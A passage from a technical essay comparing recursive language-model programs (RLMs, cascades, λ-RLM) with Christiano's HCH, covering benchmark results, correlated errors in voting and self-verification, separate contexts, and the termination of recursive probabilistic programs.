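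An RLM stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python REPL. The model sees only the prompt's length, its first few characters and instructions for accessing the rest. The model writes code, the REPL runs it, and the model gets back a shortened version of what the code printed. This repeats until the model marks an answer as final. The code can call a language model on any part of the prompt, and these calls can sit inside loops, so a few lines can launch thousands of them.

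In one run, the question was who won a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew, and the prompt contained 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. GPT-5 wrote code to search for words from the question and its own guesses at the name of the dish. It sent a promising article from the search to a helper, which returned a name. GPT-5 then made two more calls to confirm the name. The answer was correct, and the run cost about eight cents.

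This is much closer to Hugh than any of the fixed pipelines, because the second call depended on what the search had found. The variable also works like a pointer in Ought's version of HCH, since the top model can pass on a million words without reading them. The model also writes a loop to collect the helpers' replies, which Ought had considered requiring of its human workers. Zhang and colleagues don't make these comparisons, but they cite the 2021 book-summarizing program, which Christiano co-wrote, as an example of a method built for one task. The resemblance has limits. If someone asked an RLM whether 391 is prime, it would probably write a line of Python instead of calling another model.

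Zhang and colleagues vary the maximum recursion depth. At depth 0, the model has the REPL but can't call other models. At depth 1, its code can make plain calls to a helper that answers in a single response. At depth 2 or 3, a helper can get its own REPL and call further helpers, and at the limit any request for such a helper becomes a plain call. A run with a limit of 3 may never go past the first level. In the GPT-5 experiments, the helpers were the cheaper GPT-5-mini.

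The table gives the scores on four benchmarks. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about code repositories. BrowseComp-Plus has questions like the one about the festival. In OOLONG, the model gets a long list of trivia questions and has to work out, for example, which category is more common. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to list every pair of users whose questions meet some condition. The OOLONG-Pairs score combines how many of the listed pairs are correct with how many of the correct pairs are listed.

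| Model and maximum depth | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single call | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, single call | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
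| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Much of the improvement comes from the REPL rather than recursion. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose inputs are far too long for a single call, GPT-5 went from 0 to 88% with the REPL alone. OpenCode, a coding agent, scored 94% on the same task with the documents in a file, slightly more than any RLM. Helpers matter more on the two OOLONG tasks, because ordinary code can't tell whether a trivia question is about a place or a person. Without helpers, the models fell back on searching for keywords.

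Depth 1 cost an average of $0.43 per question on OOLONG, compared with $0.14 for a single call to GPT-5, though on CodeQA it was slightly cheaper ($0.11 against $0.13). Some runs cost far more than the average. At depth 2 on OOLONG, the mean was $1.10 with a standard deviation of $3.25. In a fixed graph, the programmer knows the number of calls in advance, but here the model can raise the cost by making more calls.

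Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of long chains of dependent subproblems. A single call solved 38.7% of the problems, and an RLM at depth 1 solved 50.6%. The effect varied widely by subject. Chess rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, while mathematics fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. Zhang and colleagues then added a long set of instructions, beginning "Orchestrate; don't solve," that directed the model to extract the subproblems and their dependencies first, solve them layer by layer through helpers, and check each answer before using it. The overall score rose to 65.6% and mathematics to 32.0%.

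Much of the improvement came from people telling the model how to split the problem, which is the job the RLM was supposed to take over. Even with these hints, the model had to find the subproblems itself, and the same kind of advice lowered the score of a single call to 28.6%. The best result came when a person supplied the general method and the model applied it to the problem.

Training can also teach the model to make these choices. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 filtered runs in which the larger Qwen3-Coder had acted as an RLM, and Qwen3-8B's scores on the four benchmarks rose by a median of 28%. They trained only the top model's behaviour, reasoning that a helper at the lowest level just answers an ordinary request.

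### Does more freedom help?

Deeper recursion gives more nodes the freedom that Hugh's copies have in HCH. It helped GPT-5 considerably on OOLONG-Pairs, though that benchmark has only 20 questions. On OOLONG, which has 50, the gain from depth 1 to depth 3 amounts to one question. For Qwen3-Coder, greater depth improved results on BrowseComp-Plus but hurt them on CodeQA and OOLONG. Zhang and colleagues attribute these losses to the model's frequent syntax errors, which spread to the helpers when they also have to write code. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that recursion to a constant depth can do no more than summarizing within a single context.

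Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, attempted a replication with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. He calls depth 2 untested because he worked from the version of the RLM paper that used depth 1. When the task was simply to find one phrase in a long text, both models scored 100% with a single call. DeepSeek's score fell to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, while its average time rose from 3.6 seconds with a single call to 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% with a single call, 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2, while DeepSeek scored 0%, 42.1% and 33.7%.

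Wang concludes that depth 1 can help and that depth 2 makes models "overthink". The evidence for the second claim is weak because he ran each condition only once, on 20 samples. Kimi's drop from 60% to 55% amounts to one question, and DeepSeek's drop on OOLONG to less than two. The evidence for depth 1 is also weaker than it looks. Wang reports in a debugging appendix that DeepSeek had found the answers but scored 0% because it gave them in the wrong format, so an unknown part of its rise to 42.1% at depth 1 came from better formatting.

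Kimi's loss from using an RLM at all is large enough to take seriously, but the test didn't suit the method. Wang's inputs had at most about 65,000 tokens, whereas the OOLONG inputs in the main RLM results had about 131,000, and Zhang and colleagues found that RLMs consistently beat GPT-5 only on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens. A model that can easily read the whole text has little reason to write code to examine it. RLMs were slow in both papers, though each attributes much of the delay to something avoidable. Zhang and colleagues ran all calls one after another, and Wang found models checking the same answers repeatedly.

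Some of the failures come from letting the model choose its calls. When Wang's test asked for the "magic numbers" in a text, DeepSeek at depth 2 ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28 and so on). Zhang and colleagues had to add a warning to Qwen3-Coder's prompt because the model would otherwise make thousands of calls for basic tasks.

In one OOLONG-Pairs run, Qwen3-Coder sent the trivia questions to helpers in batches, sorted the replies with code and had a complete list of pairs in a variable after the first step. It tried to return the variable but failed. It then checked the list, repeated the whole classification several times and finally wrote out a different answer, which was wrong, whereas a fixed program would have returned the variable.

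## What follows from sending every call to the same model?

In most cascades, the same model answers every call. HCH also consists of identical copies, but they are copies of a particular person, whereas the model in a cascade is a text predictor whose character depends on the prompt.

### Copies of a person and calls to a model

In the cascades that Dohan and colleagues describe, one pretrained model supplies every conditional distribution. Similarly, every copy of Hugh in HCH has the same memories, skills and values, and only the questions differ.

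A prompt can change much more than the question, though. In the Twenty Questions game, LaMDA played both Alice and Bob, and neither character was very stable. When the concept was "television", Alice replied to Bob's first question with "neither, i already know the answer" and then named the concept, which the program had hidden from Bob. Hugh might play Alice badly too, but he would know what he had agreed to do.

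A pretrained model learns to continue documents, almost all of them by writers who had no copies of themselves to consult. Companies then train the model to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. Neither kind of training teaches it to write what one chosen person would write after reading his helpers' replies. Iterated amplification does train for that, as does the version of HCH built from a predictor. Nothing in a cascade ensures that a node that reads five subanswers will draw the conclusion a prudent person would draw.

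Identical copies also cause trouble in HCH. Suppose Hugh believes that 51 is prime. Every copy believes it too, so if he asks five of them, he gets five wrong answers. He can find the mistake only by asking something else, such as whether 3 divides 51. If HCH is supposed to define his considered judgment, then a mistake that survives every question he would think of asking is part of that judgment, whereas in a cascade it is still just an error.

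### How errors add up in a tree

Take a tree in which every node asks three subquestions, with three levels below the root. It has $1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40$ nodes. If each node independently gets its part wrong 2% of the time, the chance that every node is right is

$$0.98^{40} \approx 0.45.$$

One more level makes 121 nodes and lowers the chance of an error-free tree to about 9%. A 40-node tree would need an error rate of about 0.13% per node to have a 95% chance of no errors.

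The root may still be right when some node is wrong, because a node can ignore a reply that looks odd or doesn't matter. So 45% is a lower bound on how often the tree answers correctly, assuming that correct steps lead to a correct answer.

It also matters that the errors are independent. If they all came from the same 2% of top-level questions, perhaps because the model misread those questions from the start, then 98% of the trees would contain no errors. Shared errors therefore help when every node has to be right, but they make nodes much worse at checking each other.

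### Why voting may not help

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 20% of the time. If its errors are independent from one sample to the next, a majority of five samples is wrong with probability

$$\binom{5}{3}0.2^3\,0.8^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.2^4\,0.8 + 0.2^5 \approx 0.058,$$

or about 6%. If the model is instead wrong every time on the same 20% of questions and right every time on the rest, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, however many samples the program draws.

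Real models fall in between. Suppose the model always errs on 10% of questions, and on the other 90% it errs independently one time in nine, so its overall error rate is again 20%. A majority vote of five is then wrong about 11% of the time. More votes would bring this closer to 10%, but never below it.

If errors were independent, asking every question in the 40-node tree five times and taking the majority answer would raise the chance of an error-free tree from 45% to about 99.7%, using 200 calls instead of 40. If the model always errs on the same 2% of questions, the extra 160 calls don't raise that chance.

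### A verifier with the same weights

A verifier with the same weights as the generator may share the misconception that produced a wrong answer. Asking it to check the answer still seems better than asking the same question again, because judging an answer is a different task from producing one.

In the earlier example, the verifier passed 90% of the 30 sound thoughts and 20% of the 70 unsound ones, so about 66% of what passed was sound. Now suppose that 40 of the 70 unsound thoughts come from a misconception that the verifier shares, so it passes 90% of those too. It passes 27 sound thoughts, 36 with the misconception and 6 with some other flaw, so only 39% of what passes is sound. Requiring more approvals would filter out the other flaws, but the share of sound thoughts could not exceed 43%, because the 30 sound thoughts and the 40 with the misconception pass at the same rate.

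*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier's gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the example, the gain falls from 36 percentage points to 9. The study compared 37 open models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku to graduate-level science questions. Each verifier read a problem and a proposed solution, reasoned about it, and labelled the solution correct or incorrect.

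Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking solutions from a different model family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. More accurate models were more likely to accept a wrong solution if they or a closely related model had written it.

Shared misconceptions may not explain all of this. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found that Qwen3 models checked their work unprompted in 96% of outputs and DeepSeek's models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check helps less when the model has already checked its answer.

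Other experiments are more favourable to self-checking. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports that models typically did better at picking the best of several candidate answers than at producing an answer, including when one model did both jobs. This is plausible when checking is easier than solving. For example, a model that can't find a factor of 391 may still be able to confirm that $17 \times 23 = 391$. Lu and colleagues likewise saw larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on factual recall, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. The town's question about its bridge seems closer to factual recall, since no simple calculation can confirm a recommendation.

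### How far one model's errors coincide

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted how often models repeat their mistakes. Whenever a model answered a trivia or science question wrongly, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. So voting can correct fewer errors as models improve.

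They also tested ways of detecting the errors, scoring each by the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is guessing). Measuring how much the samples vary scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its own answer was true, which amounts to using a verifier with the same weights, scored 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones.

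For answers that are numbers, the overlap can be measured more finely. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 problems from 15 open models, in teams of 2 to 30 samples that couldn't see each other's answers. They measured each error in powers of ten and split it into three parts:

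$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's overall bias, $c_j$ is the extra error shared by all its answers to question $j$, and $u_{jk}$ is the remaining error in sample $k$. Averaging shrinks only $u_{jk}$. If the right answer is ten thousand and a model's guesses cluster around a million, averaging more guesses brings the result closer to a million.

The common part $c_j$ accounted for about 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors. If errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ answers contain about as much information as

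$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.906$, thirty answers are worth 1.10 independent answers, and so are a million. Teams of thirty reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%, while unbiased samples would have reduced it by 74–79%.

The samples for a given question were statistically independent. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the error that team members shared, the remaining errors of two members were essentially uncorrelated. A cascade can therefore estimate a model's answer distribution very accurately even when that distribution is centred on the wrong number.

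Debate between the samples didn't help much either. Three rounds reduced disagreement within a team by 93% but left the common error almost unchanged. Raising the temperature changed team error by 1% at most. Giving each team member a different prompt improved the estimates, but not significantly after correction for the number of tests.

The 91% figure comes from hard questions and mostly small models. Eleven of the 15 models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, all ran without extended reasoning, and a single answer was within about a factor of three of the truth only 12–34% of the time. The correct answers also ranged from $10^{-29}$ to $10^{90}$, so errors on particular questions could be very large. On easier questions, the common part might be much smaller.

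People have the same problem to a lesser degree. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite research in which averaging one person's repeated estimates helped less than averaging different people's, though it became more helpful when the person reconsidered from a different premise. Hugh would do better to ask whether 3 divides 51 than to ask again whether 51 is prime, and a cascade would probably also do better to ask a different question than to repeat the same one.

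### How far different models' errors coincide

A programmer can send some calls to a different model, which HCH by definition doesn't allow. This helps only if the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, when random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

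Random choice is a low baseline for agreement because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would also choose the same option more than a third of the time when both were wrong. But shared errors make a program's vote less reliable whatever causes them. Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too.

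For Fermi problems, the correlation between single answers from two different models was 0.591, so thirty answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a much lower average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. Those ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and by the formula above, no number of judges with that correlation would be worth more than 4.8. The two correlations measure different things, since the first concerns the size of numerical errors and the second concerns judgments. The paper also reports that errors coincided more among the most capable judges, including judges from different providers, so switching providers doesn't reliably give an independent opinion.

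By contrast, Tan and colleagues found little overlap between the repeated mistakes of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Llama repeated Qwen's mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen kept making the same one. This may partly be because the larger model makes fewer errors, whereas Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong.

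Whether mixing models helps depends on what the mixture is compared with. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one strong model wrote 12 candidate answers per problem. Choosing among them by a consensus of different models beat taking the most common answer on all seven benchmarks, by half a point to 20 points, and also beat using a single-model verifier. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five similarly accurate models reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used a single model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

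So a second opinion from a different model is more useful than one from the same model, but a clearly better model is preferable to either if one is available. HCH has no better person to consult, because its designer has already put the chosen person at every node.

### Separate contexts

Calls can also share errors through the text they read, as when one false reply from Alice misled Bob for the rest of the "television" round. A new call that didn't include the conversation would have avoided this mistake, but it would still have had any mistake in the weights.

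Weak HCH limits such errors because each copy of Hugh reads only his own question and the replies he gets. The Primer's program and RLMs similarly keep each call's context separate.

Separate contexts save space, but they may also affect what a model learns in training. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compared two ways of training the same small model. In ordinary chain of thought, the model reads everything it has written so far. In their recursive version, the model can open a subproblem, which starts a fresh context with the same weights, and only the answer goes back to the context above. Subproblems can open further subproblems. (Zhang and colleagues use the same name for a system with a Python REPL, which this one doesn't have.)

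On problems like those in training, their theory predicts little difference. It uses a standard result about learners that pick the shortest rule consistent with the training data. If some correct rule takes $k$ bits to write down, then after $n$ random examples the learner's error rate is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at most

$$\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For example, with a 10,000-bit rule, a million examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.7%. Yang and colleagues prove that a model reading the full text can imitate the recursive one with only a constant-factor increase in description length. If that factor were two, the bound would be about 1.4%, and more data would reduce it.

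The shortest rule that fits the training data may be the wrong one. Suppose a model has to recognize strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones, and it trains on all strings of up to four digits. The only positive examples are 01 and 0011, so a list of these two strings fits the data and may be shorter than a rule that compares the number of zeros and ones. But the list fails on 000111. Yang and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut.

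A model that reads the full text has more shortcuts available. For instance, if an intermediate result happens to equal the final answer in every training example, the model could learn to copy it. The recursive model can't do this if the intermediate result is outside its current context.

They also prove that some shortcuts must fail on familiar subproblems. Suppose a model that reads the full text finds a rule shorter than any rule that fits the data using only the current subproblem. Then the model solves at least one training subproblem in its original context but gets it wrong when the subproblem appears alone. Otherwise, the short rule would also fit the data using only the current subproblem, so it couldn't be shorter than every rule that does.

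Yang and colleagues trained six-layer models on nested expressions such as `add(square(double(2)), 1)`, with arithmetic modulo 10, so the answer here is 7. With enough data, both versions became almost perfect on new expressions of the same kind, but the recursive one needed fewer examples. They then trained on expressions whose worked solutions had at most 595 tokens and tested on longer ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

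| Length of the worked solution, relative to the training limit | Recursive | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| More than 5 times | 76.4 | 9.7 |

The full-text model soon did no better than guessing a digit. The recursive model stayed accurate much longer because a long solution mostly consists of short subproblems like those in its training data. Its accuracy fell in the last row partly because some individual contexts were longer than any in training. Without those cases, it scored 85.0%.

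To see whether shortcuts caused the failures, Yang and colleagues built six training sets in which some feature of the full text always matched the answer, then tested the models on examples where the match no longer held. The recursive model scored 86.0% to 99.7% on these tests. The full-text model scored 0.3% to 14.7% and gave the answer the shortcut predicted in 70% to 99% of cases.

These six tests show that a model can be misled by a shortcut in its context, but they couldn't have favoured the full-text model, because Yang and colleagues hid every shortcut from the recursive one. The length results are better evidence that separate contexts help, since nobody planted shortcuts in those tests. Both sets of results come from small models trained from scratch on a single artificial task. A typical cascade uses a model already trained on whole documents and separates the contexts only at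 run time, so it may not get the same benefit.

The expressions are also unusually easy to evaluate in separate contexts, because `double(2)` contains everything needed to work it out. Most questions people would ask HCH are harder to split into self-contained parts. A copy of Hugh who is asked only what a ferry would cost can't tell whether the town needs one for a month of repairs or permanently, and a model call with the same prompt lacks that information too.

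## Does a recursive program of model calls always return an answer?

Suppose Hugh answers the town's question about its bridge by typing it into the machine unchanged and copying out the reply. The HCH equation requires only that the machine give the same answer Hugh would, so any reply satisfies it, whether "repair it", "close it", or something unrelated to the bridge. But a program that handled its questions this way would keep calling itself until the computer ran out of memory, and would never return an answer.

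Richard Kennaway pointed out in the comments under Christiano's post that the copies can't end the chain on their own. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy given the same question must ask the machine too. This holds for every later copy, so the chain can end only if the question changes.

### Several solutions and the least one

Theorists of programming languages usually settle such cases by choosing the least fixed point, the solution that answers as few questions as possible. It can be built in stages, starting with a machine that never replies. With this machine, Hugh can answer only the questions he can settle without asking anything. Once the machine has those answers, he can also answer the questions that depend only on them, and each later stage adds answers in the same way. The least fixed point answers only the questions that some stage answers.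 It therefore gives no answer to the question Hugh passes on, and neither does the program.

Every other solution agrees with the least one wherever the least one gives an answer, because the copies at the bottom of a finished tree answer without consulting the machine, and those answers determine all the answers above them. So solutions can disagree only about questions whose trees never end. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* defines its recursive systems in the same way. If a run needs a call that never returns, the result is undefined, and the system computes the least set of functions that satisfies the rules for calls.

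Christiano's definition of HCH doesn't pick out the least solution, and cousin_it asked him what the others might look like. One possibility was a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Suppose Hugh always asks the machine for a second opinion and adopts it if he finds it persuasive. Then both a sensible answer and a sufficiently manipulative one can satisfy the equation. Christiano agreed that if the queries aren't well-founded, meaning some chain of them can go on forever, HCH isn't unique even for a fixed person. He added that ruling out a bad solution would take work, and that he wouldn't count on a method finding the right one by itself.

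The choice of method therefore matters. Iterated amplification follows the stages above if it starts from a model with no answers and carefully imitates Hugh at each round. But a method that only checks whether a model agrees with Hugh consulting that model could settle on any solution.

The equation can also have no deterministic solution. Suppose Hugh answers a yes-or-no question by asking the machine the same question and giving the opposite answer. If the machine always says yes, Hugh always says no, so the machine doesn't imitate him. Only a machine that says yes exactly half the time would satisfy the equation.

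### Asking only smaller questions

To fix this, Kennaway proposed that Hugh ask the machine only questions that are "smaller" than his own in some well-ordered sense, and do the rest of the work himself. Well-ordered means that no sequence of ever smaller questions goes on forever. Whole numbers from zero upwards have this property, but positive fractions don't, since one can keep halving them. If every question is smaller than the one it came from, every chain of questions ends and the equation has exactly one solution.

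In some problems the ordering is obvious. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* trains a model to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a set of conditions. Each call fixes one more variable and passes on the simplified problem, so with ten variables a chain of calls can go at most ten levels below the top call. The experiments still had a limit on the number of iterations, which is sensible because a trained model may not follow the procedure it learned.

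Length gives an ordering for long documents. Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, describe λ-RLM, a system that stores the prompt as a variable like an RLM but doesn't let the model write the code that splits it. Ordinary code picks a number of pieces $k$ and a length $\tau$ that the model can read in one call. If a text is longer than $\tau$, the program cuts it into $k$ equal pieces, runs itself on each and combines the results by a fixed rule. Otherwise it calls the model once. Every piece is shorter than the text it came from, so the splitting has to stop. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the depth $d$ and the number of model calls $N$ are

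$$d = \lceil \log_k (n/\tau) \rceil, \qquad N = k^d + 1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up and the extra call picks the type of task from a menu. With a million tokens, pieces of at most 32,000 and $k = 2$, the program goes five levels deep and makes 33 calls. Some tasks, such as summarizing, need further calls to merge the partial results, but their number also has a limit.

The guarantee doesn't seem to reduce accuracy on the tasks tested. λ-RLM was more accurate than a standard RLM in 29 of 36 comparisons across nine open models and four tasks, and it was typically three to four times as fast.

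Roy and colleagues correctly prove that the program ends, but their claim about its accuracy is too strong. In the worst case, every call at the bottom has to be right. The number of these calls grows in proportion to the prompt's length, so the chance that all of them are right falls exponentially with length, which is faster than the power law they claim.

For most questions people would put to HCH, length is a poor guide to difficulty. A copy of Hugh working on the bridge might ask what the town will look like in fifty years, which is a short question but a much harder one. Vaniver, another commenter, suggested that Hugh could pass along a number showing how many times the questions have been subdivided, or the whole list of questions above the current one. The list would help a copy notice a loop in which A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. It wouldn't help with a chain of questions that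 are all different, and it would give each copy more to read than weak HCH is meant to allow.

### The chance that a run ends

A sampled model can stop a recursion that an unchanging Hugh would continue forever, because the same prompt can produce different outputs. Suppose a model passes its question on unchanged 90% of the time and answers it the other 10%. The chain then ends with probability one, after ten calls on average. Kobayashi, Dal Lago and Grellois give a similar example in *On the Termination Problem for Probabilistic Higher-Order Recursive Programs* (2018) and note that an analysis ignoring the probabilities would conclude only that the program might run forever.

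Things are less simple when a call makes several further calls. Suppose each call answers directly with probability $1-p$ and otherwise makes $b$ further calls, independently of all the others. Let $q$ be the chance that a call ever returns. It returns if it answers directly, or if all $b$ of its calls return, so

$$q = (1-p) + p\,q^b.$$

The value $q = 1$ solves this equation for any $p$ and $b$, so here too there can be several solutions. The chance of returning is the smallest one. Substituting $q = 0$, the chance of finishing within no levels of calls, into the right-hand side gives $1-p$, the chance of finishing within one level. Substituting that gives the chance for two levels, and so on. These chances increase and converge to the smallest solution.

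The average number of calls $N$ satisfies $N = 1 + pbN$, so $N = 1/(1-pb)$ when $pb < 1$. The table gives the results for $b = 2$.

| Chance $p$ of making two further calls | Ever ends | Average calls | Ends within one level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 5 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 100% | Infinite | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 67% | Infinite | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

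At $p = 0.5$, the program ends with probability one, but rare runs are so long that the average number of calls is infinite. Half the runs consist of one call, about one in 40 makes more than 1,000 calls, and about one in 1,250 makes more than a million. *Reasoning about Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (Olmedo, Kaminski and colleagues, 2016) proves that a program with a finite expected running time ends with probability one, and this case shows that the reverse isn't true.

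More calls per question can make a run less likely to end. In an example by Olmedo and colleagues, a program stops with probability one half and otherwise calls itself three times instead of twice. It ends with probability $(\sqrt{5}-1)/2$, or about 62%. In general, a run is certain to end if each call makes at most one further call on average, unless every call makes exactly one, as when Hugh always passes on his question.

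At $p = 0.6$, the runs that finish have the same distribution of shapes as runs at $p = 0.4$, with five calls on average. A developer who looked only at finished runs therefore couldn't tell the two programs apart, although the one at $p = 0.6$ fails to return a third of the time.

The extra solutions of the HCH equation also come from these never-ending runs. Suppose Hugh immediately says "repair" with probability 0.4. Otherwise he asks two copies the same question, says "repair" if both say it, and says "replace" if either says "replace". The chance $x$ that the machine returns "repair" must then satisfy $x = 0.4 + 0.6x^2$, which has the solutions 1 and 2/3. In the second solution, a third of the answers are "replace", even though a copy says "replace" only if a copy it asked has said it. A program that ran Hugh's procedure would return "repair" two-thirds of the time and run forever the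 rest of the time.

### Can anyone tell in advance?

Mathematicians call these trees branching processes and first studied them to find the probability that a family name dies out. A run that ends corresponds to a family name that dies out. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) gives the general form, which has one equation for each type of individual. The extinction probabilities are again the least solution of the equations.

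Types are useful because model calls aren't all alike. Suppose a hard question always splits into two, each of which is independently hard with probability 0.6 and otherwise easy, and the model answers easy questions directly. The chance that a hard question gets an answer is the smallest solution of $x = (0.4 + 0.6x)^2$, which is 4/9. If the probability of a subquestion being hard were 0.5 or less, the run would be certain to end, because a hard question would lead to at most one other hard question on average. A run can therefore be certain to end even if some subquestions are as hard as the original, as long as enough of them are easier.

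Recursive Markov chains extend this to programs with several procedures. A Markov chain moves at random among a set of states, and the chance of each move depends only on the current state. In a recursive Markov chain, several chains can call one another as procedures do. *Upper bounds for Newton's method on monotone polynomial systems* (2013) describes them as natural models for probabilistic programs with recursive procedures. *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Multi-Type Branching Processes and Stochastic Context-Free Grammars* (2012) proves that an algorithm can approximate the least solution for a branching process in polynomial time. For recursive Markov chains, an algorithm can decide whether a run ends with probability one using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

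A cascade doesn't fit this description in any useful way, because its next step depends on the whole prompt and each possible prompt would need its own state. With 50,000 possible tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470{,}000}$ prompts. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that in richer models, where procedures can take other procedures as arguments, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program ends with probability one.

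Deciding whether a probabilistic program ends with probability one is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the question of whether an ordinary program ever stops. If an ordinary program stops, one can find out by running it. A probabilistic program ends with probability one if, for every share below 100%, there is a number of steps within which more than that share of runs has finished, and no finite amount of running can prove or refute this. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) places the question at a level of difficulty ($\Pi^0_2$) where even a device for solving the halting problem couldn't decide it. Whether the expected running time is finite is also undecidable, but that question belongs to a different class ($\Sigma^0_2$).

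Running a program gives lower bounds on its chance of finishing. In the example with $p = 0.6$, the chance of finishing within five levels is 0.602, so the program finishes more than 60% of the time. Allowing more levels raises the bound toward two-thirds, but no number of levels is enough to prove that the chance is that high.

### What a depth limit changes

A depth limit avoids all this if each call ends and makes finitely many further calls. Its effect on the answer depends on what happens at the limit.

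Olmedo and colleagues define the meaning of a recursive program through a series of versions with increasing limits on recursion depth. Each version gives the program's exact result for runs that finish before reaching the limit, and all other runs fail. Raising the limit can therefore let more runs finish, but it never changes the answer of a run that had already finished.

Most recursive programs of model calls work differently. In the Primer's program, a call at the depth limit has to answer on its own. The program needs this limit because calls above it always split their question. With $p = 1$ and five subquestions, the smallest solution of $q = q^5$ is zero, so without the limit the program would never return.

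Suppose such a program has $p = 0.6$ and $b = 2$ and forces an answer at the third level. In 55% of runs, every call answers on its own by then, so the limit makes no difference. In the other 45%, at least one call has to answer a question it would otherwise have split. With a higher limit, at most another 12% of all runs would finish without forced answers. The remaining third would need them however high the limit was.

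When Hugh passes on his question unchanged, it goes down to the deepest copy the limit allows. That copy answers without help, and the others repeat his reply upwards. Many answers satisfy the HCH equation, and the program returns whichever one the deepest call gives. The contrary Hugh, who gives the opposite of his copy's answer, returns a different answer with each extra level. If the deepest copy says "yes", a limit of two levels returns "no" and a limit of three returns "yes", so raising the limit never settles the answer.

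A call at the limit could instead report failure, as Vaniver suggested Hugh might do when he can't make progress on a subproblem. The call above it could then split the question another way or report failure itself. If the call at the limit has to answer, the call above can't distinguish a guess from a result.

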